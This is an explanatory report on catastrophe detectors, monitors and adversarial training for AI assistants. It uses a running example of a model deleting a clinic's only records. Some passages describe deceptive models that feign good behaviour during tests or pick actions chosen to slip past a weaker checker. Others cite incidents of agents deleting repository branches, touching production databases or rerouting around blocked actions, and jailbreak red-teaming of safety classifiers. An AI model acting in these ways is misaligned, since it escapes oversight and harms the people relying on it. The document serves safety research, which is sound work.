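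*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar system at Google, also aimed at misuse. A prompted language model checks only the inputs whose probe scores fall between two thresholds, so a request with a confidently low score is again not checked further. Neither system is meant to find requests on which an honest mistake would do serious harm. The administrator is allowed to delete folders and has no bad intentions, so even a perfect misuse detector would not flag the request.

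OpenAI has come closer to escalating by stakes. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* describes a router that chooses between fast chat models and slower reasoning models, and a plan to send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model regardless of which model the user selected. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) in September 2025, Nick Turley, head of ChatGPT, said that OpenAI had begun testing this plan. The switch applies to one message at a time, and ChatGPT tells users which model is active if they ask. The Decoder noted that the plan had by then grown from acute distress to sensitive and emotional topics in general.

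A router based on difficulty would choose the wrong model for a person in acute distress who asks something easy to answer, because a bad answer could do great harm. Turley compared the new routing to the way ChatGPT already routes conversations that need more thinking. But the new router goes by topic, which is only a rough guide to how much harm an error could do. Someone who mentions a sad film might get the slower model. The request to delete "backup_old" is neither sensitive nor emotional, and nothing in OpenAI's description suggests that it would get the slower model.

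## What a catastrophe detector must achieve

A catastrophe detector judges the student's proposed action, so in the clinic it must block the deletion but let the student ask about other copies.

*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes what such a detector would have to do. ARC is a nonprofit that works mainly on alignment theory. The paper's example is a powerful engineering assistant, M, which reads a project description x and suggests an action M(x). A detector C examines the action and outputs 1 if it would cause large-scale harm and 0 if not. People want M's help with many kinds of project, but M must never suggest a catastrophic action, such as one that creates a doomsday device.

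ARC calls a behaviour catastrophic only if it must never occur in the real world. Destroying all life on Earth qualifies, but a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian doesn't. Plaut and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error. Losing the clinic's only records would count under their definition.

ARC also allows for giving C the project description, because the action alone may not show whether it is dangerous. In the clinic, the action and the description together would still not be enough, because the detector would also have to look for other copies of the folder.

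### Two requirements

ARC wants C to have a reasonable chance of catching any output from M that people would consider a catastrophe. It also wants to be able to find a useful M that almost never triggers C. A detector could meet the first requirement alone by flagging everything, or the second alone by flagging nothing.

The first requirement applies to every kind of catastrophe, so a high average detection rate is not enough. Suppose C catches 99% of catastrophic actions but never recognizes the slow corruption of backups. C would never flag an assistant whose only dangerous behavior is slowly corrupting backups, and training the assistant to avoid alarms would not remove that behavior.

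The second requirement is that some student could do the job without triggering C. This doesn't require a low false alarm rate on the current model. Suppose C flags every permanent deletion. Today's student would trigger it many times a day, nearly always harmlessly. But a different student could free up the administrator's disk space without ever triggering C, by moving old folders to cheap storage and leaving the final deletion to a person. A detector that flagged every change to every file would fail the requirement, because no student could do the job without changing files.

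A catastrophe detector C isn't informative if every useful assistant sometimes triggers it. For example, if well-behaved assistants trigger C once in a thousand actions, a developer can't use it to identify an assistant that does something terrible once in a million.

### A weaker model with more time

ARC acknowledges that nobody currently knows how to build a detector that meets both requirements. Its default plan is to use a weaker, already trusted AI system to examine the stronger system's actions. The checker is less capable, but it may well be slower and more expensive to run.

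ARC would give the checker more time than the assistant had, so the checker could go through a long plan piece by piece. It could question the assistant about the purpose of each part and look for inconsistencies in the answers. If the assistant claims that "backup_old" duplicates another folder, the checker could ask which one, then ask again in a different way. It could also run its own experiments, such as comparing the two folders file by file or deleting "backup_old" from a copy of the system to see what stops working. Finally, it could be conservative and flag any part of the action it does not understand.

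Conservative flagging produces fewer misses but more false alarms, which is usually a good trade when a miss is a catastrophe. But it makes the second requirement harder to meet, because an engineering assistant is valuable partly for designs that a weaker system would not have thought of. How well the approach works depends on how many of those designs the checker can understand once the assistant explains them.

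Flagging also works only when the checker detects its own lack of understanding. If the checker is as confident about "backup_old" as the student was, the experiments are better protection because a file-by-file comparison doesn't depend on either model's judgment.

One part of the problem is easier when the model is a distilled student, because the stronger system it imitates can serve as the checker. The student getting a bad output past the checker by being more capable is then a smaller concern than both making the same mistake.

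### A detector in use

Simpler detectors already check individual actions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic keeps a log of incidents in which its models took initiative that users had not intended. In one, a model misread an instruction and deleted branches of a remote code repository, and in another it attempted migrations against a production database. In the tool's auto mode, model-based classifiers take over the job of approving actions from the user. gu-log (2026) reproduces Anthropic's test results for a cautious first stage and for the full pipeline:

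| Test set | Examples | Type of error | First stage | Full pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real actions | 10,000 | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The full pipeline removes nearly all the false alarms, but it misses more of the actions that matter. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

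Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude looks for another route when the check blocks an action. Often that route will be harmless. But if a model tried four times to reach the same harmful result, and the check had an independent 17% chance of missing each attempt, at least one attempt would get through 53% of the time. Anthropic also reports that auto mode caught more dangerous commands than manual review in its tests, so the check can be worth having even if its miss rate is far too high for preventing the kind of catastrophe ARC is concerned with.

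### Two ways for the checker to fail

ARC warns that if M is much smarter than the checker, M may suggest a catastrophic action that the checker does not recognize. The damage depends on whether the checker has a small chance of recognizing such actions or no chance. If it has none, an assistant that knows this can act catastrophically while appearing benign. ARC is thinking of deceptive alignment, in which a system with harmful aims pretends to be benign during training so that it can cause harm later.

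The checker's other failure is to mistake a harmless action for a catastrophe. Small, carefully chosen changes to a picture can make an image classifier give it almost any label, and some harmless actions may confuse a checker in the same way. If ordinary inputs lead even benign assistants to produce such actions, the false alarms can outnumber the times a deceptive assistant slips up during training. The developer then can't tell benign assistants from deceptive ones.

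### Why a small chance of detection can be enough

A checker that recognizes only 1% of catastrophic actions is nearly useless as a filter on a deployed assistant, because the first catastrophic action has a 99% chance of going ahead and nobody can undo it.

In training, the developer can look at alarms across a huge number of proposed actions, none of which anyone carries out. Let r be the probability that the assistant proposes a catastrophic action on a given input, and d the probability that the detector recognizes it. If there are no false alarms, the detector fires at a rate of rd. A developer who gets this rate below some small number δ therefore knows that

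r < δ/d.

With d = 1% and δ at one in a billion, r is below one in ten million. This guarantee is a hundred times weaker than it would be with a perfect detector, but it still holds even though the detector is poor. ARC applies the same reasoning to a vault's security system, where a skilled thief might fool the sensors yet still "get caught one-in-a-trillion times".

The value of d must stay above zero for every kind of catastrophe, and the assistant must not be able to predict which attempts the detector will catch. If it can, it will make only the attempts that the detector misses, for which d is zero.

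Someone also has to measure rd. If r is one in a million and d is 1%, the detector fires once in 100 million inputs. If it fired only once in a trillion, no developer could wait for an alarm. ARC's plan therefore needs a way to estimate how often the detector would fire without seeing it fire. False alarms have to be rarer still, so in this example a benign assistant would have to trigger the detector well under once in 100 million inputs, a far stricter standard than the 0.4% in Anthropic's test.

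ARC thinks rough estimates would be enough, because catastrophic actions are so complex that a benign system won't produce one by accident, while a deceptive system would choose them deliberately and so produce them much more often. That seems reasonable for a doomsday device, but it doesn't apply to the clinic, where one short command destroys the records and a benign student can issue it by mistake. For errors like that, the developer needs to know the accident rate itself, which a detector with an unknown d can't measure.

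### Actions chosen to look benign

An assistant trying to get a harmful action past the checker would pick one that looks harmless. ARC hopes to use a method it calls mechanistic anomaly detection to tell whether an action looks harmless because it is harmless or because the assistant chose it for its appearance.

The usual example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault watched by cameras. In the training examples nobody tampers with the cameras, so they show the diamond because it is there. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes finding this normal reason and testing whether it still applies to each new input. If someone has placed a picture of the diamond in front of the lens, the image looks right for a different reason, and the method should raise an alarm even though a person watching the screen would notice nothing. In the clinic, a deletion might normally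 look safe because the student has found a second copy of the records. If the student had instead relabelled an empty folder as the second copy, the deletion would look safe for a different reason.

The mechanisms may not always differ enough for a detector to distinguish them. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* leaves open whether assuming distinct mechanisms is enough to rule out tampering.

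It is also unclear what counts as the same reason. If the clinic moves its backups to a new provider, every later deletion looks safe for a new reason, and a strict test would flag them all. A loose test might accept too much, because an assistant that behaves well only until it can gain by behaving badly has, in one sense, the same reason for its good and bad actions. ARC's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* recommends a series of posts by a former researcher, David Matolcsi, to readers interested in the objections to its agenda.

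The problem is easier when the model is a student distilled from a stronger system, because an anomaly can then be defined as any action the stronger system would not have taken. The check would have to detect such actions without running the stronger system, using roughly as much compute as the student. Even this looks difficult, because the two systems may reach their actions in different ways. The student may decide from the folder's name in a single step, while the stronger system searches the network for copies, and the student's computation may contain nothing that corresponds to that search.

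*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) used models' internal features to flag test inputs that differed substantially from the training inputs. The detectors separated normal from anomalous cases well on only some tasks.

ARC has since turned mostly to other problems. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an ARC researcher, speaking for himself, writes that nobody has turned the hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that the work is "mostly on the back burner". Christiano, again ARC's executive director, writes in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that he expects the bottleneck to be finding explanations of neural networks at all. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' labour obsolete. An operator choosing a detector now can't count on this method.

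### When to consult an expensive check

A checker that questions the student and runs experiments is slow, and ARC assumes that running C on every output after training would take too many resources, so only some actions can be checked. Bandit learning with catastrophes is a simplified theory of how to choose which ones. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among a fixed set of options and sees the resulting rewards. Here each option has a reward of at most 1 and a probability C of causing a catastrophe, which carries a penalty of 1/τ. For the clinic's records, 1/τ is 100,000.

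In one version, the learner practises before deployment, and its mistakes do no harm because they happen in a simulation or are only evaluated by a human. If one in a million ordinary requests concerns the only copy of something, practising on ordinary requests will rarely expose the learner to such cases. It therefore also practises on inputs drawn from its own guess about where catastrophes occur. If one in a hundred of these inputs involves a sole copy, such cases appear 10,000 times as often as in real traffic, and the learner divides their penalties by 10,000 to compensate.

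The guess must give each input at least 1/a of the probability it has among true catastrophes, for some number a. The theory also assumes that the learner knows the distribution of ordinary traffic and that at least one option carries no risk. The amount of practice required then depends on a instead of τ. The standard bound on the number of practice steps is proportional to (1 + 1/τ)², which is about 10 billion with the clinic's costs. If the learner accepts a shortfall of ε, the new bound is proportional to (1 + a(1 + ε))², which is about 12,000 for a = 100 and ε = 0.1. Both are worst-case bounds, so the real saving may be smaller. There is no guarantee if the guess gives folders like "backup_old" zero probability.

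Another version has no separate practice period, and an adversary may choose the rewards and risks at every step. The learner either acts, which earns a payoff but teaches it nothing, or spends the step on a check, which reveals the reward and the risk but earns nothing. The ideal probability of checking is

min(C/(zτ), 1),

where z is the loss the learner is prepared to tolerate. C/τ is the chance of a catastrophe times its cost, so this is a gradual form of the rule pL > c. With z = 10 and the clinic's costs, the learner always checks an action that has a one in 10,000 chance of destroying the records. If the chance is one in 100,000, it checks a tenth of the time.

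The learner isn't given C, so it uses estimates of how often to check. The estimates must never be too low, and their total must be at most H times the ideal total. If these conditions hold and at least one option is always safe, then with high probability the number of checks and the shortfall from the best single option are both of order T^(5/6) over T steps, however large the loss from a catastrophe. Ignoring constants, the learner checks 100,000 times in a million steps, or 10% of the time, and this share falls to 1% only after a trillion steps. A shortfall of 100,000 units is negligible when a catastrophe means a loss of 10²⁰ units, a size the theory is meant to cover, but in the clinic it equals the loss of one folder.

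A real student falls far short of these conditions. Its estimate for "backup_old" is too low, and even one such estimate violates the assumption. An operator could raise all the estimates to be safe, but that would increase H. Suppose the ideal rule would check only the 100 high-stakes inputs in a million, and the operator has to flag 200,000 to be sure of including them. H is then about 2,000. The bound on checks grows with H and here exceeds a million, so it doesn't rule out checking every input. The theory also assumes that each check reveals the true probability of catastrophe, but a real checker's verdict can be wrong.

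Plaut and colleagues avoid two of these assumptions, because their learner needs neither risk estimates nor checks that reveal the risk. It asks its mentor at random at a low rate, and also whenever an input is too far from every earlier input on which the mentor took the action the learner is considering. However, the bound on the number of questions in T steps grows with n, the number of features that describe an input. The bound is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), which is T^(5/6) again for one feature. For ten features, ignoring constants and logarithms, it allows about 720,000 questions in a million steps, and a useful description of an office request would probably have far more than ten features.

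### When blocking is not safe

A filter helps only if the system has something safe to do after an alarm. A programming tool can usually leave the files unchanged and try another approach, but a self-driving car at speed can't just do nothing. ARC notes that filtering an assistant's outputs in a high-stakes situation might itself be catastrophic if no safe fallback exists.

Suppose malicious software is encrypting the clinic's files, and the student proposes wiping the infected server at once. The checker estimates a 10% chance that the server holds the only copy of the records, so wiping it has an expected loss of 10,000 units. If waiting gives the attack a 50% chance of destroying the records anyway, blocking the wipe is worse, with an expected loss of 50,000. If there were no attack and waiting had an expected loss of only 1 unit, the same 10% chance would be ample reason to block.

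The detector therefore has to compare what will happen if the proposed action goes ahead with what will happen if it is blocked. Conservative flagging works badly in emergencies, because they are unfamiliar and likely to include something the detector can't interpret. Using the detector only in training avoids delaying real actions, but the assistant must then handle emergencies correctly without its help.

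*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* reduces the difficulty to a choice called "Heaven or Hell", in which one untried action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the learner cannot tell which is which. Some researchers avoid this problem by assuming that the learner already knows a safe way to behave. Others, including Plaut and colleagues in this paper, give the learner a mentor. In the paper's model, the mentor answers before the learner has to act, but in an emergency there may not be time for that.

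An operator can sometimes create the missing fallback in advance. If the clinic takes hourly snapshots that neither the student nor an attacker can alter, wiping the server loses at most an hour's work, and the student can act immediately. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid the application if no available mentor is almost always safe. For the clinic, that could mean withholding permission to wipe servers until the snapshots are running.

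## Adversarial training to reduce missed catastrophes

In adversarial training, a developer can invent dangerous situations before deployment, see what the system does in them and train it on its failures. *Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) sets out a general form of this method. It defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people aren't willing to let it happen even once. Its example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 mph in a residential area and hits a pedestrian, so the paper uses the word more broadly than ARC later did.

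### Learning with catastrophes

In Christiano's model, an agent goes through a series of episodes. Each episode produces a transcript of everything the agent observed and did, along with a reward between 0 and 1. During training, the developer can show any transcript to an oracle, which decides whether it is catastrophic. For a weak system, the oracle could be a human quality analyst. For a powerful one, Christiano wants a team of humans and AI systems that is more competent than the agent. The agent has no time to consult the oracle while it is acting in the real world.

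The oracle also judges invented transcripts, so training can start before the agent has taken any real action. The clinic's developer could write a conversation in which an administrator asks to have the only copy of the records deleted, and train the student on it before giving it access to any files.

A transcript should count as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible. The plausibility condition excludes, for instance, a hoax in which every log and file listing is faked to show a second copy that doesn't exist, and every colleague lies about it too.

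One catastrophe in real use counts as immediate failure. Christiano therefore measures a training method by its probability of catastrophic failure and by the total reward it collects if no catastrophe occurs. A student that refuses every request never causes a catastrophe but collects very little reward. The goal is to do as well as the best policy, within some class, that never makes a catastrophic decision. This is slightly weaker than the usual goal in reinforcement learning, which is to do as well as the best policy in the whole class, since that policy may take a small risk of catastrophe for a little more reward.

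With unlimited use of the oracle, the problem is easy. Before each episode, the developer runs the agent in every possible environment. If any transcript is catastrophic, the developer adds it to the training data with a reward of −1 and searches again. Christiano points out that the number of corrections a competent learner needs is at most the time it takes to learn an optimal catastrophe-free policy plus the number of episodes. The search makes the method impractical. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ strings of twenty words, and the contents of the folders add further possibilities.

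Christiano's practical version replaces the search with an adversary, or red team, that plays the part of the environment and wins if the transcript is catastrophic. Before each real episode, the agent must beat the adversary in a set number of games in a row. If the adversary wins a game, the agent trains on that transcript with a reward of −1 and the count starts again. The adversary also learns, getting +1 for each win and −1 for each loss. The hope is that if the adversary can't produce a catastrophe, the real environment can't either. Christiano wrote that the approach has serious problems and that he didn't think it could work on its own, though he thought other techniques could supplement it.

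### What the agent should answer for

Christiano assumes that some policies never lead to a catastrophic transcript, whatever the environment does. In the comments on the post, Rohin Shah called this a strong assumption. If the environment can do anything and the oracle judges only outcomes, any disaster can happen regardless of the agent's actions. For example, the clinic's drive might fail during a game of chess. The developer must therefore either limit what the environment can do or have the oracle judge the agent's decisions.

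A commenter named rmoehn replied that Christiano's oracle does see the agent's actions, and that Christiano's two conditions already cover the point. Shah answered that this weakens the goal from never letting a catastrophe happen to avoiding those the agent could have foreseen. Rmoehn thought the weaker goal was sensible, because an agent responsible for every possible catastrophe would spend much of its effort preventing disasters instead of doing its task. They agreed that the oracle has to decide what the agent is accountable for, and that the post should have said so.

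Shah also wondered whether the training was necessary, since a corrigible agent (roughly, one that tries to help its operators and lets them correct it) would probably know enough to avoid catastrophes even if it were not very capable. Shah accepted Wei Dai's reply that without such training, an agent might look corrigible on the training data but do something malign after deployment.

Another commenter, avturchin, suggested training a separate model to predict the oracle's verdicts and consulting it when there is no time to ask the oracle. The first substantial experiment used a very similar design.

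### The injury experiment

Christiano proposed the project that Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) describe in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. Their system reads three sentences of a story and adds a fourth, which must not introduce a physical injury to any character. Fictional injuries were a convenient stand-in for catastrophes because non-experts can recognize them and there is no automatic source of correct answers.

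One language model wrote the new sentences. A smaller one, the classifier, estimated the probability that each sentence introduced an injury. If the estimate was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and tried another. The classifier was a catastrophe detector, and the system failed whenever the classifier missed an injury.

Training started with 166,210 story excerpts, about 10% of which contractors had labelled as injurious. The researchers then ran three rounds of attacks on the classifier. In the first, contractors wrote injurious examples that the classifier scored below 5%. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased these to make more. In the third, contractors wrote new ones with the help of software. After each round, the researchers labelled the results and retrained the classifier, adding 18,910 examples in all.

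They set the threshold as low as they could without noticeably reducing the quality of the stories. The system discarded any sentence with an estimated injury probability above about 0.2%. The table shows how four versions of the classifier did on 100,033 ordinary excerpts, of which 2,447 contained injuries. In the last column, 50% would mean that readers liked the filtered and unfiltered stories equally.

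| Training data | Injuries missed | False alarm rate | Readers' preference for filtered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary excerpts | 2 | 25.5% | 49.3% |
| Plus manual attacks | 3 | 27.0% | 49.6% |
| Plus paraphrases | 2 | 27.8% | 49.2% |
| Plus software-assisted attacks | 2 | 24.5% | 49.4% |

On ordinary text, the miss rate was about 0.1% before adversarial training, and training on the attacks didn't lower it. The rate was low almost entirely because of the strict threshold, which rejected a quarter of the harmless sentences. That was acceptable because the system could write new ones. An equally strict stakes classifier would send a quarter of the clinic's harmless requests to the stronger system.

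Adversarial training made the classifier harder to attack. Without the software, contractors needed an average of 20 minutes to find a failure in the original classifier and 44 minutes in the final one. With the software, the average rose from 13 minutes to 26.

### Why doubling the search time is not enough

At 26 minutes per failure, a contractor can still find about 18 failures in an eight-hour day, compared with 37 at 13 minutes. The search time would have to double about 12 more times before a full-time contractor found only one failure a year.

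Search time also doesn't measure how often failures occur when nobody is looking for them. Suppose a stakes classifier misses 1,000 phrasings of a dangerous request, all equally easy for an attacker to find, and adversarial training removes 500 of them. Finding a missed phrasing now takes twice as long. But if those 500 are strange phrasings that cause only 1% of the misses in real traffic, the clinic's miss rate falls by 1%.

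Ziegler and colleagues' ordinary test gives a better idea of what users would see. The final classifier passed about 74,000 of the excerpts, and two of those contained injuries, a rate of about one in 37,000. At that rate, about 2,700 of every 100 million passed excerpts would contain injuries. This estimate is very rough because it is based on only two misses.

### The reassessment

In September 2022, Ziegler published *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, which was much less positive than the team's first announcement. The team had aimed to build a system that, as far as they could tell, never produced an injury. Ziegler wrote that they "fell well short of that target", that random sampling still found failures, and that adversarial training had not reduced their rate.

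Some of the failures were obvious. After the paper came out, a colleague spent about 40 minutes using the software to write a sentence that the classifier missed, though it plainly describes a man's sudden, violent death. The classifier gave the sentence a 0.10% chance of being injurious, below the final threshold of 0.18%.

A commenter, Quintin Pope, reported that GPT-3 also got this example wrong when asked directly, but reliably got it right when the prompt made it go through the text piece by piece. Nate Thomas of Redwood replied that another model's success was unsurprising, because the attack had targeted this classifier. The relevant test is how easily someone could find a failure by attacking the other model with the same tools. Pope's result is still a reason to try a slower second check that reasons before it answers, though that check would need its own red team.

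Ziegler suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognize signs of the attacks. A classifier that flags oddly edited sentences is harder for the contractors to fool, but it doesn't necessarily recognize more injuries in ordinary prose.

The classifier also learned surprisingly little from the software-assisted attacks. With a cutoff of 50% instead of the strict threshold, it labeled more than 99% of the attacks in a validation set harmless, although most attacks of this kind were injurious. Ziegler attributed this to the models being too small to learn much from about 6,000 examples.

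Ziegler thought the team's own choices might explain the result, so he didn't conclude that adversarial training can't work. The team told contractors to get the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so they mostly wrote borderline cases, such as a hint that someone had cut another person's throat the day before. The classifier therefore got little training on blatant failures. The team also updated it only once while collecting the software-assisted attacks, which let contractors reuse tactics that worked. Ziegler would instead have asked for the most blatant failures and retrained after many small batches.

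### Training the student or the classifier

Christiano's method trains the agent that acts, which in the clinic is the student. The red team looks for requests that lead the student to do something catastrophic, and the student learns to respond differently. Ziegler and colleagues trained only the filter and didn't train the story writer to avoid injuries.

A developer could train a stakes classifier the same way, but the red team would look for high-stakes requests that the classifier labels as harmless, including ones the student would handle correctly.

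Training the student may be easier when a catastrophe requires skill. Ziegler's example is an AI system that hacks into its own data centre and feeds its operators false data. A system that can do this should also be able to learn not to, while one that can't is harmless in that respect. But the injury classifier could fail because it didn't understand a sentence. For future experiments, Ziegler therefore wanted to count only vividly described injuries and to train the story writer itself.

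Deleting the patient records takes no skill, but the student could still learn the safe habit of moving old folders to storage without identifying which ones matter. A stakes classifier has to identify those folders or flag every deletion.

A developer can train both the student and the classifier, but using the classifier to train the student is risky. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that a main system is more likely to exploit a helper model if the helper's output is part of the main system's training signal. If the clinic's developer penalizes the student whenever the classifier raises an alarm, the student may learn to act in ways the classifier misses. Distillation avoids this incentive because a student that only imitates the stronger system gains nothing by fooling the classifier.

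If one red team supplies the training examples for both models, both may be weak against attacks that team didn't think of, and they would tend to miss the same inputs.

### Hardened classifiers at Anthropic

Anthropic has since tested adversarially trained classifiers on a much larger scale. The classifiers target misuse, specifically help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but this problem also involves rare inputs and very harmful misses.

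In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained one classifier to check users' requests and another to check the model's responses. Language models wrote the training examples from lists of permitted and forbidden content. A language model also generated red-team attacks for the training data.

The researchers then invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for success. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody got it to answer all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One participant seemed to have done so, but a fault in the surrounding software had let it keep sending text briefly after the classifier was triggered.

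The prototype refused far more requests than later versions. An improved version refused more than 95% of attacks in an automated test using attacks held out of the training data, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. On real traffic, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%. These moderate increases don't apply to the prototype, which is the system people spent 3,000 hours attacking. The rise from 14% to more than 95% doesn't show how much adversarial examples helped, because it compares having classifiers with having none.

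The later paper *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four systems by the number of high-risk vulnerabilities that people found. An attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computing cost, relative to the first system | Share of real traffic refused |
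|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and response classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that sees both together | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Activation probe, then a combined check | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The last system has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per attempt, but too few vulnerabilities were found to show that it is more robust than the previous system. At the previous system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 1.7 vulnerabilities, so finding one is unsurprising. The researchers also changed the questions and payments between some of the tests, and the systems guarded different Claude models.

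The reduction in compute is much clearer, since the probe adds almost none and sends only about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so the refusal rate for scientists may be higher than the low average.

Combining the probe with a separate classifier also worked better than combining two separate classifiers, whose scores were more strongly correlated with each other. This fits McKenzie and colleagues' evidence that probes and language models make different mistakes.

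### What has to go right

Adversarial training can make missed catastrophes very rare only if four conditions hold. The examples it finds must be labeled correctly, the red team must cover the kinds of situations that will arise in deployment, the training must generalize to cases the red team missed, and the model must not behave differently when it suspects it is being tested.

#### Correct labels

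Training on a wrong label teaches the model the mistake. If a labeller sees only the administrator's command, they will probably mark the deletion of "backup_old" as harmless. Repeating such examples would make the classifier more confident that the input is harmless, when it should be flagging it. The labeller needs to know whether other copies exist, even if the classifier's input won't include that information.

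For the ordinary injury test, Ziegler and colleagues had two people label each excerpt and a third settle any disagreement. But with only two misses among 2,447 injuries, a few wrong labels could still change the measured miss rate severalfold.

Anthropic's researchers used language models to list the details a harmful answer would contain and to grade each response against that list. This makes it practical to label hundreds of thousands of attempts, but the labels depend on where the researchers set the threshold. An attack that always gets a third of the detail an unguarded model would give would never count as a high-risk vulnerability, though it might still reveal something dangerous.

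In both projects, a grader could judge the harm largely from the text. Judging harm is much harder when an action's effects depend on the rest of a computer system, and a grader might need to run experiments like those ARC proposes for its checker.

#### A red team that reaches what deployment will reach

Google DeepMind (2022) cites Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew within 16 hours, after users got it to post racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked the one that occurred. Google DeepMind proposed adding automated methods of finding failures, because paying people to do it limits the number and variety of failures they find.

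The skill and resources of the red team also affect the result. Anthropic's paid programme tested a system that used a low-compute classifier followed by a stronger one, and no participant found an attack that got detailed answers to all eight questions. Experts outside the programme found such attacks using automated tools and a great deal of effort. A developer who looked only at the programme's results would have thought the system safer than it was.

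The clinic also has to worry about dangerous requests from people who aren't trying to fool the classifier. These requests may be short, polite and ordinary, unlike the elaborate text a red team may produce. Researchers at Anthropic describe a method called abstractive red-teaming, which searches for categories of realistic queries that often lead a model to violate a principle it is supposed to follow. A model generates many queries in each category, and the researchers score the responses and combine the scores. If one query in 100,000 falls into a category where the model fails 10% of the time, users will see about one failure per million queries.

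This approach fits accidental catastrophes better than a search for the strangest possible input does. It might find a category such as "requests to clear out old folders." But the clinic's developer would need to generate the folders and backups as well as the requests, and the method would have to score the loss of records instead of violations of a principle.

#### Generalization beyond the cases found

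The final injury classifier resisted most of the software-assisted attacks that had worked on earlier versions. But attacks that beat the final version worked nearly as well on the earlier ones. Most of its remaining weaknesses had therefore been there from the start, and three rounds of adversarial training had not removed them.

Anthropic's researchers also found that robustness to known attacks didn't extend to every new kind. In further tests, they found two classes of attack that could get past the system that uses separate request and response classifiers. Such attacks tend to make the guarded model less capable. On the science questions in GPQA Diamond, one attack reduced accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3% and another reduced it to 49%. This variation still concerned the researchers because it suggested that attackers could find versions that did less damage to the model's abilities.

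Their main remedy was to let one classifier see the response together with the request, giving it information the old response classifier lacked. They reused the existing request classifier without any special training. The rate of high-risk vulnerabilities fell by about half, although the second system's rate is based on only two vulnerabilities.

In the clinic, too, more examples can't make up for missing information. A classifier that sees only the command can't learn which folders hold the only copy of their data, no matter how many commands to delete "backup_old" the red team supplies.

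#### The same behaviour under test

A student could learn to behave well only when a situation looks like a test. The classifier's response to telltale signs in the injury experiment may have been an innocent version of this problem. Ziegler expects the same difficulty with much more advanced AI, because a model trained on attacks too weak to fool it may learn to defend against those attacks without becoming robust in general.

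He proposed improving the injury classifier with more rounds of attack and retraining. Once the classifier caught every example that looked adversarial, contractors would have to write about injuries in text that looked ordinary, and the classifier would have to learn to recognize the injuries themselves.

This might not work on a student with harmful aims that deliberately behaves well during tests. Suppose it recognizes 999 out of 1,000 of the red team's games as tests. It would then mistake 1,000 out of a million games for real opportunities. If it deleted the records in all 1,000, the red team would catch it many times over. If it deleted them at only one in 10,000 apparently real opportunities, the red team would have about a 10% chance of seeing even one deletion.

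Realistic tests would help. The clinic's developer could replay real requests on a full copy of its system, with logs, old files and other users, instead of planting "backup_old" on an empty server. Christiano's condition that observations be plausible would also make tests more realistic, but a plausible situation can still contain clues that it is a test. The classifiers in the injury and weapons experiments scored text and took no actions, so their results are very weak evidence about how a student would behave if it suspected a test.

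## Estimating failure rates too small to observe

Suppose the clinic's developer finishes adversarial training, runs the student on a million realistic requests and sees it destroy nothing. A student that fails once in a million requests would pass this test 37% of the time, and one that fails once in ten million would pass it 90% of the time. The developer therefore can't use the result to distinguish either of them from a student that never fails. A system's tail risk is the probability of a failure so rare that ordinary sampling is unlikely to show it.

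### Zero failures in N trials

Let r be the true failure rate and N the number of independent trials. Each trial passes with probability 1 − r, so all of them pass with probability

(1 − r)ᴺ ≈ e^(−rN).

The developer can rule out any r that would make a clean test less than 5% likely. Setting e^(−rN) = 0.05 gives rN = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. So with 95% confidence,

r ≤ 3/N.

If a student has no failures in N trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/N, so certifying a rate below one in a million takes about 3,000,000 clean trials. The 95% means that a student with a rate above the bound would pass the test less than 5% of the time. Requiring 99% confidence raises the bound to about 4.6/N. One failure during the test raises the 95% bound to about 4.7/N. If the developer trains the failure away, the result is a new student, which needs fresh trials.

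The bound is weak compared with what a deployment needs. If the student passes N trials without a failure and then handles M requests, the bound allows up to 3M/N expected failures, which is three even when the test is as large as the deployment. A clinic that sends a million requests a year would need 300 million trials without a failure to lower the bound to one expected failure per century.

The trials must also be independent. If the student's mistake comes from the folder's name, three million paraphrases of the request to delete "backup_old" amount to little more than one trial.

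### Which trials count toward the miss rate

A developer can estimate a stakes classifier's miss rate only from inputs that are truly high-stakes. The table uses the earlier assumption that 100 in a million requests are high-stakes.

| Miss rate to certify | High-stakes inputs needed, with none missed | Ordinary requests containing that many |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 3 million |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 30 million |
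| 0.01% | 30,000 | 300 million |

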